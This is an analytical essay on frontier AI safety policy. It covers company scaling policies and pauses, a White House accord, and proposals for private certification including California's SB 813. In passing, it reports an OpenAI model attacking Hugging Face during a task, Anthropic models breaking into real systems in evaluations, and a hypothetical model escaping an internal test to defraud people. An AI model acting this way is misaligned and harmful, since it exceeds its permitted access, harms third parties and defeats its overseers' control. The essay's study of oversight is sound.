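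Anthropic made a smaller change in May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards. It decided that its security under this standard didn't have to withstand sophisticated insiders. It explained that few employees could steal a model, so they did not significantly affect the risk. This may well be right, but Anthropic didn't need anyone outside the company to agree before it changed the standard.

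The pledge to pause went in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations on its own. It still promises to delay a model in two situations, both of which depend on competitors:

- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
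- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one company is careless, or in which nobody can tell whether one is. Anthropic accepts that it will often not know which situation it is in. In terms of the race model, it has moved from always being safe towards being safe when its rivals are. Han and colleagues included a similar strategy, in which a developer starts out safe and then copies its rival. Adding this strategy did not shrink the dilemma zone when the prize was close.

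Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition between developers. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. Its danger thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing them didn't establish that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the results arrived. The political climate had turned against regulation. And some of the safeguards it had planned for future models, such as security against the most capable state attackers,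 might be impossible for one company to achieve.

A developer without competitors would face the same technical problems, but it could wait until it had solved them. Anthropic instead changed its promise before reaching the levels at which the promise would have been hardest to keep. This was more honest than redefining those levels to make compliance easy, which Anthropic says it considered and rejected, but it still left the public without the commitment.

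Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a safety roadmap that it describes as public goals, not hard commitments. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company has followed its main procedures. These measures could help outsiders discover a danger, but don't let them prevent a release. Anthropic's board can also change the policy after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

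Anthropic says it had to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons in order to meet the standard set by its earlier policy. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. Competition can therefore spread precautions as well as discourage them, provided they aren't too burdensome. Anthropic could implement the ASL-3 safeguards on its own but warned that it might not be able to implement stricter ones alone.

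State laws require developers to publish a framework, but they do not make every promise in it compulsory. Anthropic and OpenAI both cover their legal duties in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) explains that its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond current legal requirements. Those are the practices it can most easily abandon under pressure. Anthropic would prefer third parties to oversee all relevant developers and decide whether their safety arguments are good enough. It expects this oversight may take the form of national regulation, with private auditors and standards bodies doing what they can in the meantime.

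### Whether the pauses came first

Both companies nevertheless held back work in 2026, contrary to a simple reading of the race model. In early August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and promised to ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

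On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for models it meant to deploy. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, told reporters that paused work would stay on hold for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

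These announcements followed an incident in which an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to complete a task. OpenAI afterward paused some work with models that could run code or reach the internet, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. The government had already suspended access to an Anthropic model in June, showing that it might intervene. OpenAI said it was not responding only to the breach.

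The Astra pause is the best evidence for that claim. OpenAI acted on its own test results, said that Astra had taken no part in the attack, and had begun tightening security during the model's development. But the company had just seen what a less controlled model could do, so its decision doesn't show whether it would have paused because of the test results alone.

In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026, and two weeks later it placed Astra at that level. OpenAI's announcement, *Path to Astra*, describes stronger safeguards for the release and links to the 2025 version of the framework. Under both the 2023 and 2025 rules, OpenAI itself judged whether its safeguards were sufficient for release. The 2023 rule would have required it to conclude that they had reduced Astra's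 risk to "medium", while the 2025 rule required it to conclude that they sufficiently minimised the risk.

OpenAI went beyond temporary pauses. In November, it set out its precautions for research, internal use and public release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains models without an internet connection, and training stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online. OpenAI can also halt the output of models in research within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

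Anthropic's restraint also followed security incidents. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reported that its own models had broken into real systems during evaluations. Amodei later announced a training delay, at the end of November.

Some precautions came before any disaster. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 even though it wasn't certain that its models had become dangerous enough to need them. But those safeguards were affordable, while the measures that halted training came after incidents. Two companies are too few to establish a general rule, and the order of events doesn't prove that the incidents caused the halts. Still, an incident could easily lead a company to halt training, because it raises the company's estimate of the danger to itself. It may also lead competitors to slow down, so the company would lose less ground by pausing. Developers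 can learn from an incident in this way only if the harm can be repaired.

The pauses also suggest that the companies don't regard the race as entirely winner-takes-all. A two-week pause is a delay of about 4% over a year, and in the model a company that delayed even that long would lose the whole prize to a reckless rival. OpenAI evidently thought it could survive the delay. It is much less clear whether either company would accept a delay of a year.

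### The White House accord

If all the main developers promise to be careful at the same time, none has to fear being the only careful one. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and representatives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Most of the companies sent their chief executives, but co-founder Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

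Under the one-page accord, each company agrees to monitor its models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and to prevent the models from hacking other systems. An internal team must check that these controls work, and an independent auditor or evaluator must also assess them. A committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

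The signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, although they plan to meet regularly to develop standards. Until those standards exist, favorable audits of different companies will be hard to compare. That limits how much the audits can reassure competitors, and reassurance is the main benefit a voluntary agreement could provide in the upper part of the dilemma zone. In the lower part, where a company would gain by cheating while its rivals were careful, the accord helps little because nobody can enforce it. It also gives nobody outside a company the power to hold back a model.

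The companies agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", in the text quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. But at the unveiling, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Trump called the arrangement "self-policing". In October, he created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to coordinate federal policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Its report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due within 120 days, around the start of February 2027.

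The signatories later agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, and that deadline is the first clear test of compliance. A company can meet it by choosing its own auditor, whose findings will go to a committee of the company's board.

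## How private certification is meant to work

Unlike the White House accord, two older proposals would require private examiners to hold a government licence. Under one, called regulatory markets, every developer would have to hire a licensed examiner. Under the other, which Dean Ball published in 2025, developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would gain protection from some lawsuits.

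### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that existing AI rules call for systems to be "fair" or "robust" without explaining what a system must do to qualify. Governments leave the details to standards bodies, whose committees consist mostly of engineers from the companies that will use the standards. The public has little say in the committees' choices, and the standards still don't supply the details. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard under which Anthropic holds a certificate, requires a company to set objectives for its AI and take steps to meet them, but the company chooses the objectives.

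Regulatory markets would divide the work differently:

1. The government decides what result it wants. It might set a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety.
2. Private organisations, commercial or non-profit, develop ways of achieving that result. They might write rules and carry out inspections, or build software that monitors a company's systems automatically.
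3. The government tests these methods and licenses the organisations whose methods work.
4. Each developer must buy regulation from a licensed organisation. It can choose the cheapest and can switch later.
5. The government keeps checking the results. It can attach conditions to a licence, suspend it or revoke it.

Because every licensed regulator must meet the government's standard, Hadfield and Clark expect regulators to compete on cost and efficiency rather than on how much safety they provide. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) describes a similar arrangement for lawyers that England and Wales have had since a 2007 law. A public board approves the bodies that regulate lawyers, and certain kinds of legal work require a licence from one of these bodies.

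The 2026 article applies the idea to biological weapons. The government would set a deadline for developers of frontier models to hire a licensed red-teaming company, which would attack a model to find out what harmful help it could give. A group of experts would license companies whose tests justified "high confidence" that a model would not help terrorists make dangerous toxins. The experts would decide what counted as high confidence and revise their judgment as they learned more.

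The powers the government gave private regulators would determine whether a model that failed had to stay in the laboratory. Hadfield and Clark would let the regulators collect fines and impose requirements, and the 2020 version also mentions revoking licences to operate. So requiring developers to buy regulatory services isn't the same as requiring approval, but a government could add that requirement by forbidding release until the private regulator agreed.

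The government can judge a regulator by its results fairly easily when the harm is car accidents, but catastrophes are too rare for this. In the invented example used earlier, 2% of new models are dangerous. If a red-teaming company caught 80% of them, there would be a 96% chance that it could examine ten models without a catastrophe following. If it caught none, the chance would still be 82%. The government would therefore learn very little from a clean record and would have to examine the company's tests. It could, for example, give each company a model with a known dangerous ability and see whether the company found it. Officials would need considerable expertise to do this well, and Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still have to recruit technical experts.

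Hadfield and Clark also hope that officials would have less to supervise, perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. This advantage disappears for frontier AI, where the Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five developers. If five regulators examined five developers, officials would have just as many organisations to watch, and a regulator that lost its only client would have no income. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition would be hard to sustain with only two or three developers. The Institute suggests that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent.

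The medical-device programme that Clark and Hadfield describe as promising had far more customers than there are frontier AI developers. In August 2018, it had 14 auditing organisations and 2,711 participating manufacturers, an average of nearly 200 per auditor. Regulators in five countries accepted the same audit. Licensing private AI regulators in many countries might attract more regulators, but it wouldn't create more frontier developers for them to regulate.

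### Ball's opt-in certificate

Ball drew heavily on regulatory markets but made joining voluntary. When he published his plan, he was a fellow at several organisations, including Fathom, a non-profit that has since turned the plan into model legislation.

A legislature would create a commission of outside experts and officials who know about AI. The commission would license private bodies that were technically credible and independent of the industry. Each body would publish its own safety and security standards, certify developers that met them, and audit those developers every year. In return, certified developers would receive a safe harbour protecting them from tort lawsuits over harm that other people caused by misusing their models. Ball compares AI to the telephone network, since fraud victims can't sue the phone company whose lines the fraudster used.

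The safe harbour would not protect a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, for instance if a model escaped during an internal test and defrauded people. A certifier could withdraw the protection from a developer that broke its standards, and the commission could revoke the licence of a certifier that ignored such violations.

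Ball would certify developers instead of individual models, because companies change their models often. The certifier could then examine research practices and internal deployment, which a test of a finished product might miss. But as with Illinois's annual audits, a new model could come out long before the next check, unless the certifier's standards required a test before release.

Ball likens private certification to bank supervision, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026). The comparison fits because both involve continuing oversight of a whole company. But American bank supervisors are public officials who can order a bank to stop a risky practice, whereas a private certifier could only withdraw its certificate.

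Both plans use licensed private examiners, but it matters that only a regulatory market requires developers to hire one. If every licensed regulator turned a developer away in a regulatory market, it could not lawfully carry on, while under Ball's plan it could release the same model and would only miss out on protection from lawsuits. A compulsory rule also binds a developer's rivals, so a careful company doesn't fall behind by obeying it. Under an opt-in rule, developers that skip the certificate can release sooner, and they may be the ones that most need examining. A company with few assets has less reason to want protection from lawsuits, because a lawsuit can't take more than it has.

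Ball considers it an advantage that developers could choose between his system and existing tort law. Those that found tort law less burdensome could stay with it, so his system would have to compete with the present one. But the public wouldn't get to choose, so the outcome would show which arrangement developers prefer, not which one better protects the public.

Lawmakers have since tried both mandatory and opt-in verification. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, as in a regulatory market. California's SB 813, which failed, offered an opt-in safe harbour. Connecticut enacted an opt-in pilot in spring 2026, under which the state may approve up to five verifiers. According to the Institute for Law & AI, their certificates would help a company in court but not shield it completely. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* still describes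 verification as opt-in.

A writer in Fortune (2026) defended the FRONTIER Act by comparing its verifiers with the outside checks on aircraft, medicines and company accounts. Only the comparison with company accounts is close, because aircraft and medicines need a government agency's approval and the bill doesn't require such approval.

### When a certifier loses its licence

Developers that can choose their certifier may look for a lenient one. Ball's main guard against this evaluator shopping is a shared penalty. If the commission revokes a certifier's licence, every developer that body certified loses the safe harbour, even those that did nothing wrong. Suppose companies A and B both use the most lenient certifier, and one of B's models causes a major harm. The commission can then revoke the certifier's licence, which exposes A to lawsuits as well. If A foresees this, it should choose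 a stricter certifier.

For this to work, A must be able to tell how strictly the certifier treats B, although much of that information would be confidential. A must also believe the commission would carry out its threat to revoke the certifier's licence. There are so few frontier developers that one popular certifier might have most of them as clients. Revoking its licence would expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once, possibly during a crisis, and all the affected companies would lobby against the revocation.

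The guard could even encourage developers to share a certifier. Suppose each of five developers has a 1% chance of causing a major harm, and losing the safe harbour would cost a developer 100. After such a harm, the commission would revoke the certifier's licence 80% of the time if it had one client, but only 10% of the time if it had all five. A developer with its own certifier would have an expected loss of 0.8. Joining the other four would expose it to their mistakes too, but its expected loss would fall to about 0.5, so it would be safer with the popular certifier, however lenient that certifier was.

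The threat to withdraw a private certifier's approved status can be hard to use. Clark and Hadfield explain that this threat lost credibility with credit-rating agencies because so many financial rules and contracts had come to depend on their ratings.

In what appear to be his own replies to readers on his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Ball accepts that revoking a licence would be "a really expensive thing for a state to do", so the harm would "need to be quite bad". He thinks this gives certifiers a reason to care especially about major harms. But this is a poor defence when a single major harm could be irreversible. A commission that waits for a disaster before revoking a licence will let a careless certifier keep operating through the smaller failures that might have served as warnings.

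Milder penalties would be easier to use than revoking a licence. Hadfield and Clark would let the government suspend a licence or attach conditions to it, and would consider limits on each regulator's market share. The commission could also give developers a few months to pass another certifier's audit before they lost their protection. It would then be more willing to revoke a licence, but developers would have less to fear from choosing a lenient certifier. Regulatory markets face a similar difficulty, because developers whose regulator had lost its licence would all need a new regulator at the same time. The threat of revocation is believable against a small certifier with one or two clients, but much less believable against a dominant one.

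### Whether a public regulator would do worse

Ball warns that interest groups could capture a central AI regulator. Even honest officials tend to defer to companies that know more than they do. He also worries about the professions that AI threatens, including law, teaching and health care. A single regulator would give them all one place to lobby for restrictions, such as a rule that a licensed professional must review any AI output that competes with the profession's work.

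This is a good argument against a regulator with authority over everything AI does, but it is much weaker against an office that can consider only a few catastrophic-risk categories, since a teachers' union would gain little by lobbying an office that deals with pathogens. Ball relies on such a limit himself. He would bar his commission from considering anything beyond the harms the safe harbour covers and deny it broad rulemaking power. If a statute can confine a commission this way, it can also confine an agency. Private certifiers would also be open to capture, because the developers they examined would be their customers.

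He also expects examiners to need advanced AI, for example to write new tests automatically, and government agencies are usually slow to adopt new technology. Hadfield and Clark add that public engineers lack the incentives and support to invent such tools. An agency could still buy the tools from private companies and make the decision itself. It would need staff who could tell a good test from a bad one, but so would a commission that licensed certifiers. Ball doesn't consider recruitment a problem unique to government, because the British and American AI safety institutes had, by most accounts, hired able experts.

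Ball's evidence about funding is stronger. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, enforces limits on AI chip exports. Both parties have often supported this work, but Ball reported in 2025 that the bureau lacked the money to do it properly and relied on outdated computer systems. CAISI's small budget suggests that a model-testing agency could be underfunded too. Private bodies could raise money from philanthropists and charge their clients.

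Congress could also let an agency charge developers, and a private system would still need well-funded officials to supervise it. Clark and Hadfield cite a government report on the Federal Aviation Administration, which lets manufacturers' employees do some of its safety work. One inspector was responsible for nearly 400 of these employees and reviewed the work of only nine in a year.

Developers would also have to trust their examiner with commercial secrets. Ball thinks they would trust a neutral private body more than an agency that might use the information against them. Developers already share some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. But Ball's commission could investigate certifiers and developers, so the government might obtain the information anyway. Examiners of biological risks may also need government secrets. Ball's own list of useful safeguards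 includes giving models to the government for national security tests before release.

He favours several competing certifiers because people rarely want a monopoly to supply something valuable. Certifiers could try different methods and specialise in particular kinds of AI, such as open models or robotics. Competition would also discourage them from making their rules ever more complicated and expensive.

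Competition usually improves products because customers suffer when a product is bad. But a developer that buys a weak safety audit saves time and money, while most of the danger falls on other people. Competing certifiers will therefore improve safety only if somebody can measure how well they do so. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that no public or private institution has evaluated frontier models at scale. When a reader on Hyperdimensional objected that existing tests weren't good enough for certification, the reply was that they still weren't, but that they should be more mature in about a year.

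A government could also pay several teams to develop rival tests and decide for itself which results were good enough. The teams could then experiment without having to please AI developers. Even supporters of private governance see a need for public supervision. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* concedes that private bodies in earlier industries handled technical coordination well but always "required something more", such as the federal supervision of FINRA.

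Underfunding is the most serious of these objections for a public examiner that checks for a short list of dangers. None of them is a good reason to let a developer make the final decision on its own dangerous model.

### Who could stop a release

In a 2025 essay for The Dispatch, *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, the AI policy researcher Anton Leicht objects that private governance mostly takes effect after deployment. A reckless developer might later face ruinous lawsuits, but nobody would stop it from releasing a model. He also doubts that lawsuits would deter people who believe their next model will transform the world and make them far richer and more powerful.

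Ball intends certification to prevent harm before it happens, and a certifier could require tests before every release. But a company can still gain by releasing a model that has failed a voluntary test, as in the invented example, and an opt-in certifier could not stop the release. The criticism in The Dispatch is therefore right that such a certifier would lack the power to intervene, even if it examined the model in time. The criticism applies less to regulatory markets, because a government could give private regulators that power.

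Leicht also worries that governments would lose touch with the technology. If private bodies did the examining, officials would have less reason to stay close to experts and the industry. Lawmakers would also have less reason to make liability law more predictable, because developers would seek certificates only while they feared lawsuits. In an emergency, only the government would have the authority to act, and it might not understand the situation well enough.

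This is a prediction, and an opt-in system might not weaken agencies that Congress already underfunds. But Hadfield and Clark, who support regulatory markets, say in their 2026 article that a core risk is governments failing to invest in oversight. They describe regulatory markets as an urgent addition to other kinds of regulation, not the right solution everywhere, and accept that the system cannot make up for "a lack of political will". Their critic Leicht agreed with Ball's overall vision of market-driven AI in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*. He would accept private certification if governments built up their own expertise at the same time.

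### What remains for irreversible harms

Ball's basic plan would protect a certified developer from misuse claims no matter how large the harm. But he would let legislators limit this safe harbour to incidents below a certain size, such as $500 million in property damage or a set number of deaths. Above that threshold, a court could presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victims proved otherwise, or the protection could end completely. A neutral party would have to estimate the damage before any lawsuit.

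California's SB 53 counts property damage as catastrophic only above $1 billion, so a $500 million threshold would weaken or remove the protection in all those cases. That seems fairer to the victims, but it would do little to prevent catastrophes no developer could pay for. Ball seems to agree. The replies on Hyperdimensional compare AI catastrophes to what a Chinese invasion would be for TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. A company that expects to be ruined whatever it does may see little point in planning for it.

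In the invented example, a company that took the test would still have a 0.4% chance of releasing a dangerous model, and it could pay only 50 if it did. Protection from catastrophe claims would therefore save the company only 0.2 on average, but it would need a benefit of at least 13.4 to take the test. Legislators could end the safe harbour for catastrophes without driving many developers away from testing, but restoring liability would not make developers much more careful.

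The public would then have to rely mainly on the certifier's standards. A good certifier might demand thorough tests of whether a model can help users with pathogens, and a developer might agree because it wanted protection from ordinary lawsuits and a certificate to show its customers. Protection against an epidemic would depend on how much the developer valued those smaller benefits. The developer could give up the certificate whenever the certifier asked for too much, and would be most tempted to do so when a test had found something dangerous in a valuable model.

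## What makes a developer seek a certificate

A developer that is free to refuse an examination will agree to one only if it expects to gain. The certificate must therefore be worth more to the developer than the certifier's fee plus whatever it loses by releasing its model later. In symbols, a developer applies when

B > F + w × c

where B is the value of the certificate, F is the fee, w is the number of weeks the examination delays the release, and c is the cost of each week.

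Suppose a certificate would bring a developer $40 million in new contracts, cheaper insurance and avoided legal costs. The certifier charges $5 million and needs three weeks, and each week of delay costs $8 million in lost business. The developer would gain 40 − 5 − 24 = $11 million, so it applies. If a rival then announces a launch, customers who would have waited may sign with the rival, which raises the cost of delay to $15 million a week. The developer would now lose $10 million by applying, so it releases the model without a certificate, even though the model's danger and the test's quality haven't changed.

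The developer stops applying once a week's delay costs more than about $11.7 million. Lowering the fee would hardly help, because after the rival's announcement even a free certificate would leave the developer $5 million worse off. Shortening the delay would help much more. If the examination delayed the release by only one week, the developer would gain $20 million despite the rival's announcement. A certifier could save that time honestly by starting work before the model was finished. It could also drop its slowest tests, which would save the developer just as much. For biological risks, the slowest tests are laboratory trials, which may also be the most informative.

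The number of releases matters too. Suppose being certified for a year is worth the $40 million, and the developer releases four models that year. Testing each one before release would cost $20 million in fees and $96 million in delay, for a net loss of $76 million. An annual inspection of the company, with no delay to releases, would leave the developer $35 million better off. An opt-in certifier that wants clients therefore has good reason to inspect companies once a year rather than test each model, even though irreversible harms call for a check before release.

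If every developer had to wait for an examination, c would fall, because customers could not switch to a rival that had skipped it. A voluntary certificate leaves rivals free to skip the examination, so it does nothing to solve the race problem.

### What a certificate is worth today

Four things could give a frontier developer a reason to apply, and they differ a good deal in strength.

- Protection from lawsuits is weak. Ball's safe harbour remains a proposal, Connecticut's pilot offers help in court but no complete shield, and California removed its version before passing the law.
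- Insurance terms are also weak. Frontier developers can buy only limited cover, and a discount on a small policy is worth little to a company with billions in revenue.
- Customers matter more. Many businesses already pay outside firms to audit their AI systems, according to CIO Dive, and a company selling to banks or hospitals can use a certificate to answer their questions about security.
- Legal duty is the strongest, because the developer must buy the examination whether or not it gains by it. The first such duty in an American state begins in Illinois in 2028.

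The White House accord's December deadline for hiring an auditor adds some pressure before then, but nobody has licensed auditors for the purpose.

Customers demand some kinds of safety more than others. A bank wants to know whether a model will leak its data or give its clients wrong answers. It has much less reason to pay extra for a model that would refuse to help a stranger make a pathogen, because it would bear only a tiny part of the harm. Government buyers could ask on the public's behalf, but they too tend to set conditions that suit their own work. A national security memorandum of June 2026, described by Mondaq (2026), requires that no company be able to disable, without the government's prior approval, an AI system that soldiers depend on. This condition protects the government as a customer, but has little to do with whether the model is safe to sell to others.

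### What fire insurers did for electrical safety

The best precedent for demand from insurers is Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation that tests products for safety. William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer, founded it in Chicago in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who faced new claims because of electric lighting. An insurer could charge more for a building with untested wiring or refuse to cover it, so builders wanted tested products and manufacturers paid for the tests. City codes and workplace rules later also required tested equipment, so the laboratory's business no longer depended on insurers alone.

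Fires were common enough for insurers to learn from claims which products were dangerous, and a typical fire was small enough for them to pay for. Insurers also had contracts with building owners, who could influence the choice of wiring. Thousands of manufacturers needed tests, so the laboratory could turn one away without losing most of its income.

Unlike electrical fires, an AI-assisted epidemic would be too rare to learn from and too large to pay for, and the victims' insurers would have no say over the model that the attacker used. A hospital's insurer could insist that the hospital buy a certified model, but an attacker could still use an uncertified one against it. The comparison with electrical fires works much better for ordinary failures, such as a customer-service system that invents a refund policy, because the business that chose the system suffers the loss and its insurer can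 ask what testing the system has had.

Insurers have so far been cautious about covering even ordinary AI failures. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that excludes AI altogether has no reason to care whether a model is certified.

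Some specialists do insure AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and Armilla began selling AI liability cover through the Lloyd's market in 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, most resembles the early Underwriters Laboratories because it offers a standard for AI agents, audits against that standard, and insurance. These products mainly serve businesses that build or use AI applications, whose losses an insurer could plausibly pay.

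Frontier developers have found insurance harder to get. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources put the amount far lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the $1 billion in property damage that can make an incident catastrophic under California's SB 53. An insurer with that much at stake might well demand good security and careful testing, but it would have little financial reason to distinguish between a $1 billion disaster and a $1 trillion one, because it would pay the same amount for either.

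### Whether the riskiest developers would volunteer

In the invented case, the $40 million was calculated on the assumption that the developer would pass. Suppose instead that it gets the money only if it passes the test from earlier examples, which fails 80% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. The fee and three weeks' delay at the original price cost $29 million. A developer that knows its model is safe can expect to gain $9 million by applying. One that knows its model is dangerous has only a 20% chance of receiving the $40 million, so it can expect to lose $21 million and will not apply.

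This sorting is partly useful. If safe developers apply and dangerous ones don't, customers can learn something from a missing certificate, and the certifier has fewer unsafe models to catch. But the dangerous models still reach the public, and they can harm people who never chose to use them, even if careful customers avoid them.

Developers often don't know whether their model is dangerous. One that put the chance of danger at 2%, as in the earlier example, would apply because it would expect to gain about $8.4 million. The examiner might then find a danger the developer didn't know about. But the developer could also run a similar test privately first and apply only if the model passed, and then the official examination would rarely find anything.

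A risky developer expects more lawsuits, so it may value legal protection more than a safer one does. With this test, a developer that knew its model was dangerous would apply if a certificate were worth more than $145 million to it. If the test caught only half of dangerous models, that threshold would fall to $58 million. Generous protection combined with a lenient examiner could therefore attract the developers that certification should keep out, and those that passed would be immune from lawsuits.

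There is too little experience to say which of these effects would be strongest among frontier developers. The public record on California's bill offers at most a hint. Anthropic, which already published risk reports and used outside testers, supported the bill and was the only frontier developer among the organisations whose positions appear in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The others' silence doesn't mean they would refuse certification, and a developer gives up much less by supporting a bill than by delaying a model.

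### How California's certificate lost its reward

California's SB 813 became law in September 2026 without its proposed safe harbour. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in February 2025 as a bill on how long occupational therapists must keep records. A month later he replaced the whole text with a plan for private AI certifiers, and the part about lawsuits then changed several times.

| Text | Who would choose the examiners | Effect of a certificate or audit in a lawsuit |
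|---|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | The Attorney General | A defence against liability, except for intentional misconduct |
| 1 May 2025 | The Attorney General | The court presumes reasonable care unless evidence shows otherwise |
| 5 January 2026 | A new state commission | None stated |
| 9 September 2026, as signed | The Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant but does not settle the case |

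The first AI version of SB 813 offered developers a defence if a certified model injured somebody or damaged property, provided that the certificate was valid at the time of the injury. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for the April 2025 hearing, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), called this "near total immunity" and noted that it would also protect companies that used a certified model carelessly. In its example, a company notices serious faults in a certified driving system but puts the cars on public streets anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not sue the company or the developer.

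The committee also expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, had told the committee that only a handful of organisations, including Fathom itself, were likely to qualify as certifiers. Other opponents pointed out that a developer could keep its protection while the Attorney General was removing its certifier. This is weaker than Ball's plan, under which developers would lose the safe harbour when their certifier was removed.

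Consumer lawyers opposed the defence, arguing that courts can already consider whether a company followed a good safety standard. If so, a rigorous certificate has some legal value without a new statute, and a special defence matters most when the certificate is poor. To answer this strong objection, supporters of certification would have to show that juries are too unpredictable to reward good practice. The committee suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough of a reward.

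McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a weaker reward for certification, a rebuttable presumption. A court would start by assuming that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, and the victim could overturn the assumption with evidence. The new text protected only developers, and required certifiers to examine particular models and applications. The bill stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee in May 2025, and when it moved again in January 2026, McNerney had removed the presumption.

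TechNet, a trade association that had also opposed the earlier version, now complained that the plan "lacks clear incentives", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The complaint was fair. Under the January text, examiners would still have certified models and withdrawn certificates, but a developer would have gained nothing from the state by applying. The commission could have recommended safety requirements for the state's own AI purchases, which might have given certificates some commercial value, but that role was also dropped.

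By summer, the commission was to write two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance with state law and a stricter one for developers that wanted to show they had done better. The Assembly Appropriations Committee thought the ongoing costs would probably reach tens of millions of dollars. By late August the bill no longer included the commission, and both chambers passed the rest by large majorities.

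### What California enacted

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how private bodies can apply to become independent verification organisations and what they must show. The agency must consider their technical skill, methods and independence from the companies they assess, and decide when to suspend or remove them. Each organisation will report to the agency and the legislature every year, beginning at least 12 months after its designation.

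The law expressly provides that no developer has to hire one of these organisations, and that publishing the criteria does not amount to a state endorsement of any AI system. It no longer requires the organisations to issue or withdraw certificates, so they could assess a model without declaring that it had passed. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit under one of the standards the agency identifies is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

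That sentence could still create a little demand for audits. A developer might commission one hoping to show a jury that it had been careful. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, feared that developers would in practice be expected to get audits for this reason. But victims could presumably also use an audit that found serious faults, which might deter some developers from commissioning one.

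Anthropic supported the law because it officially recognizes people who can assess a model's dangers, whom Anthropic distinguished from auditors who check a company's internal controls. A companion law, AB 1405 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, covers those auditors and requires the same agency to open a public register by 1 January 2029. From that day, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of the AI controls needed to comply with California law without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

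Registered auditors must disclose the standards they use, explain in each report what they could not examine, and keep their evidence for ten years. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules after giving it a chance to fix the problem. Registration otherwise mostly requires supplying information and paying a fee, and the register must carry a notice that the state does not endorse anyone on it. Customers will be able to find an auditor and report misconduct, but they won't learn from the register alone whether the auditor is any good.

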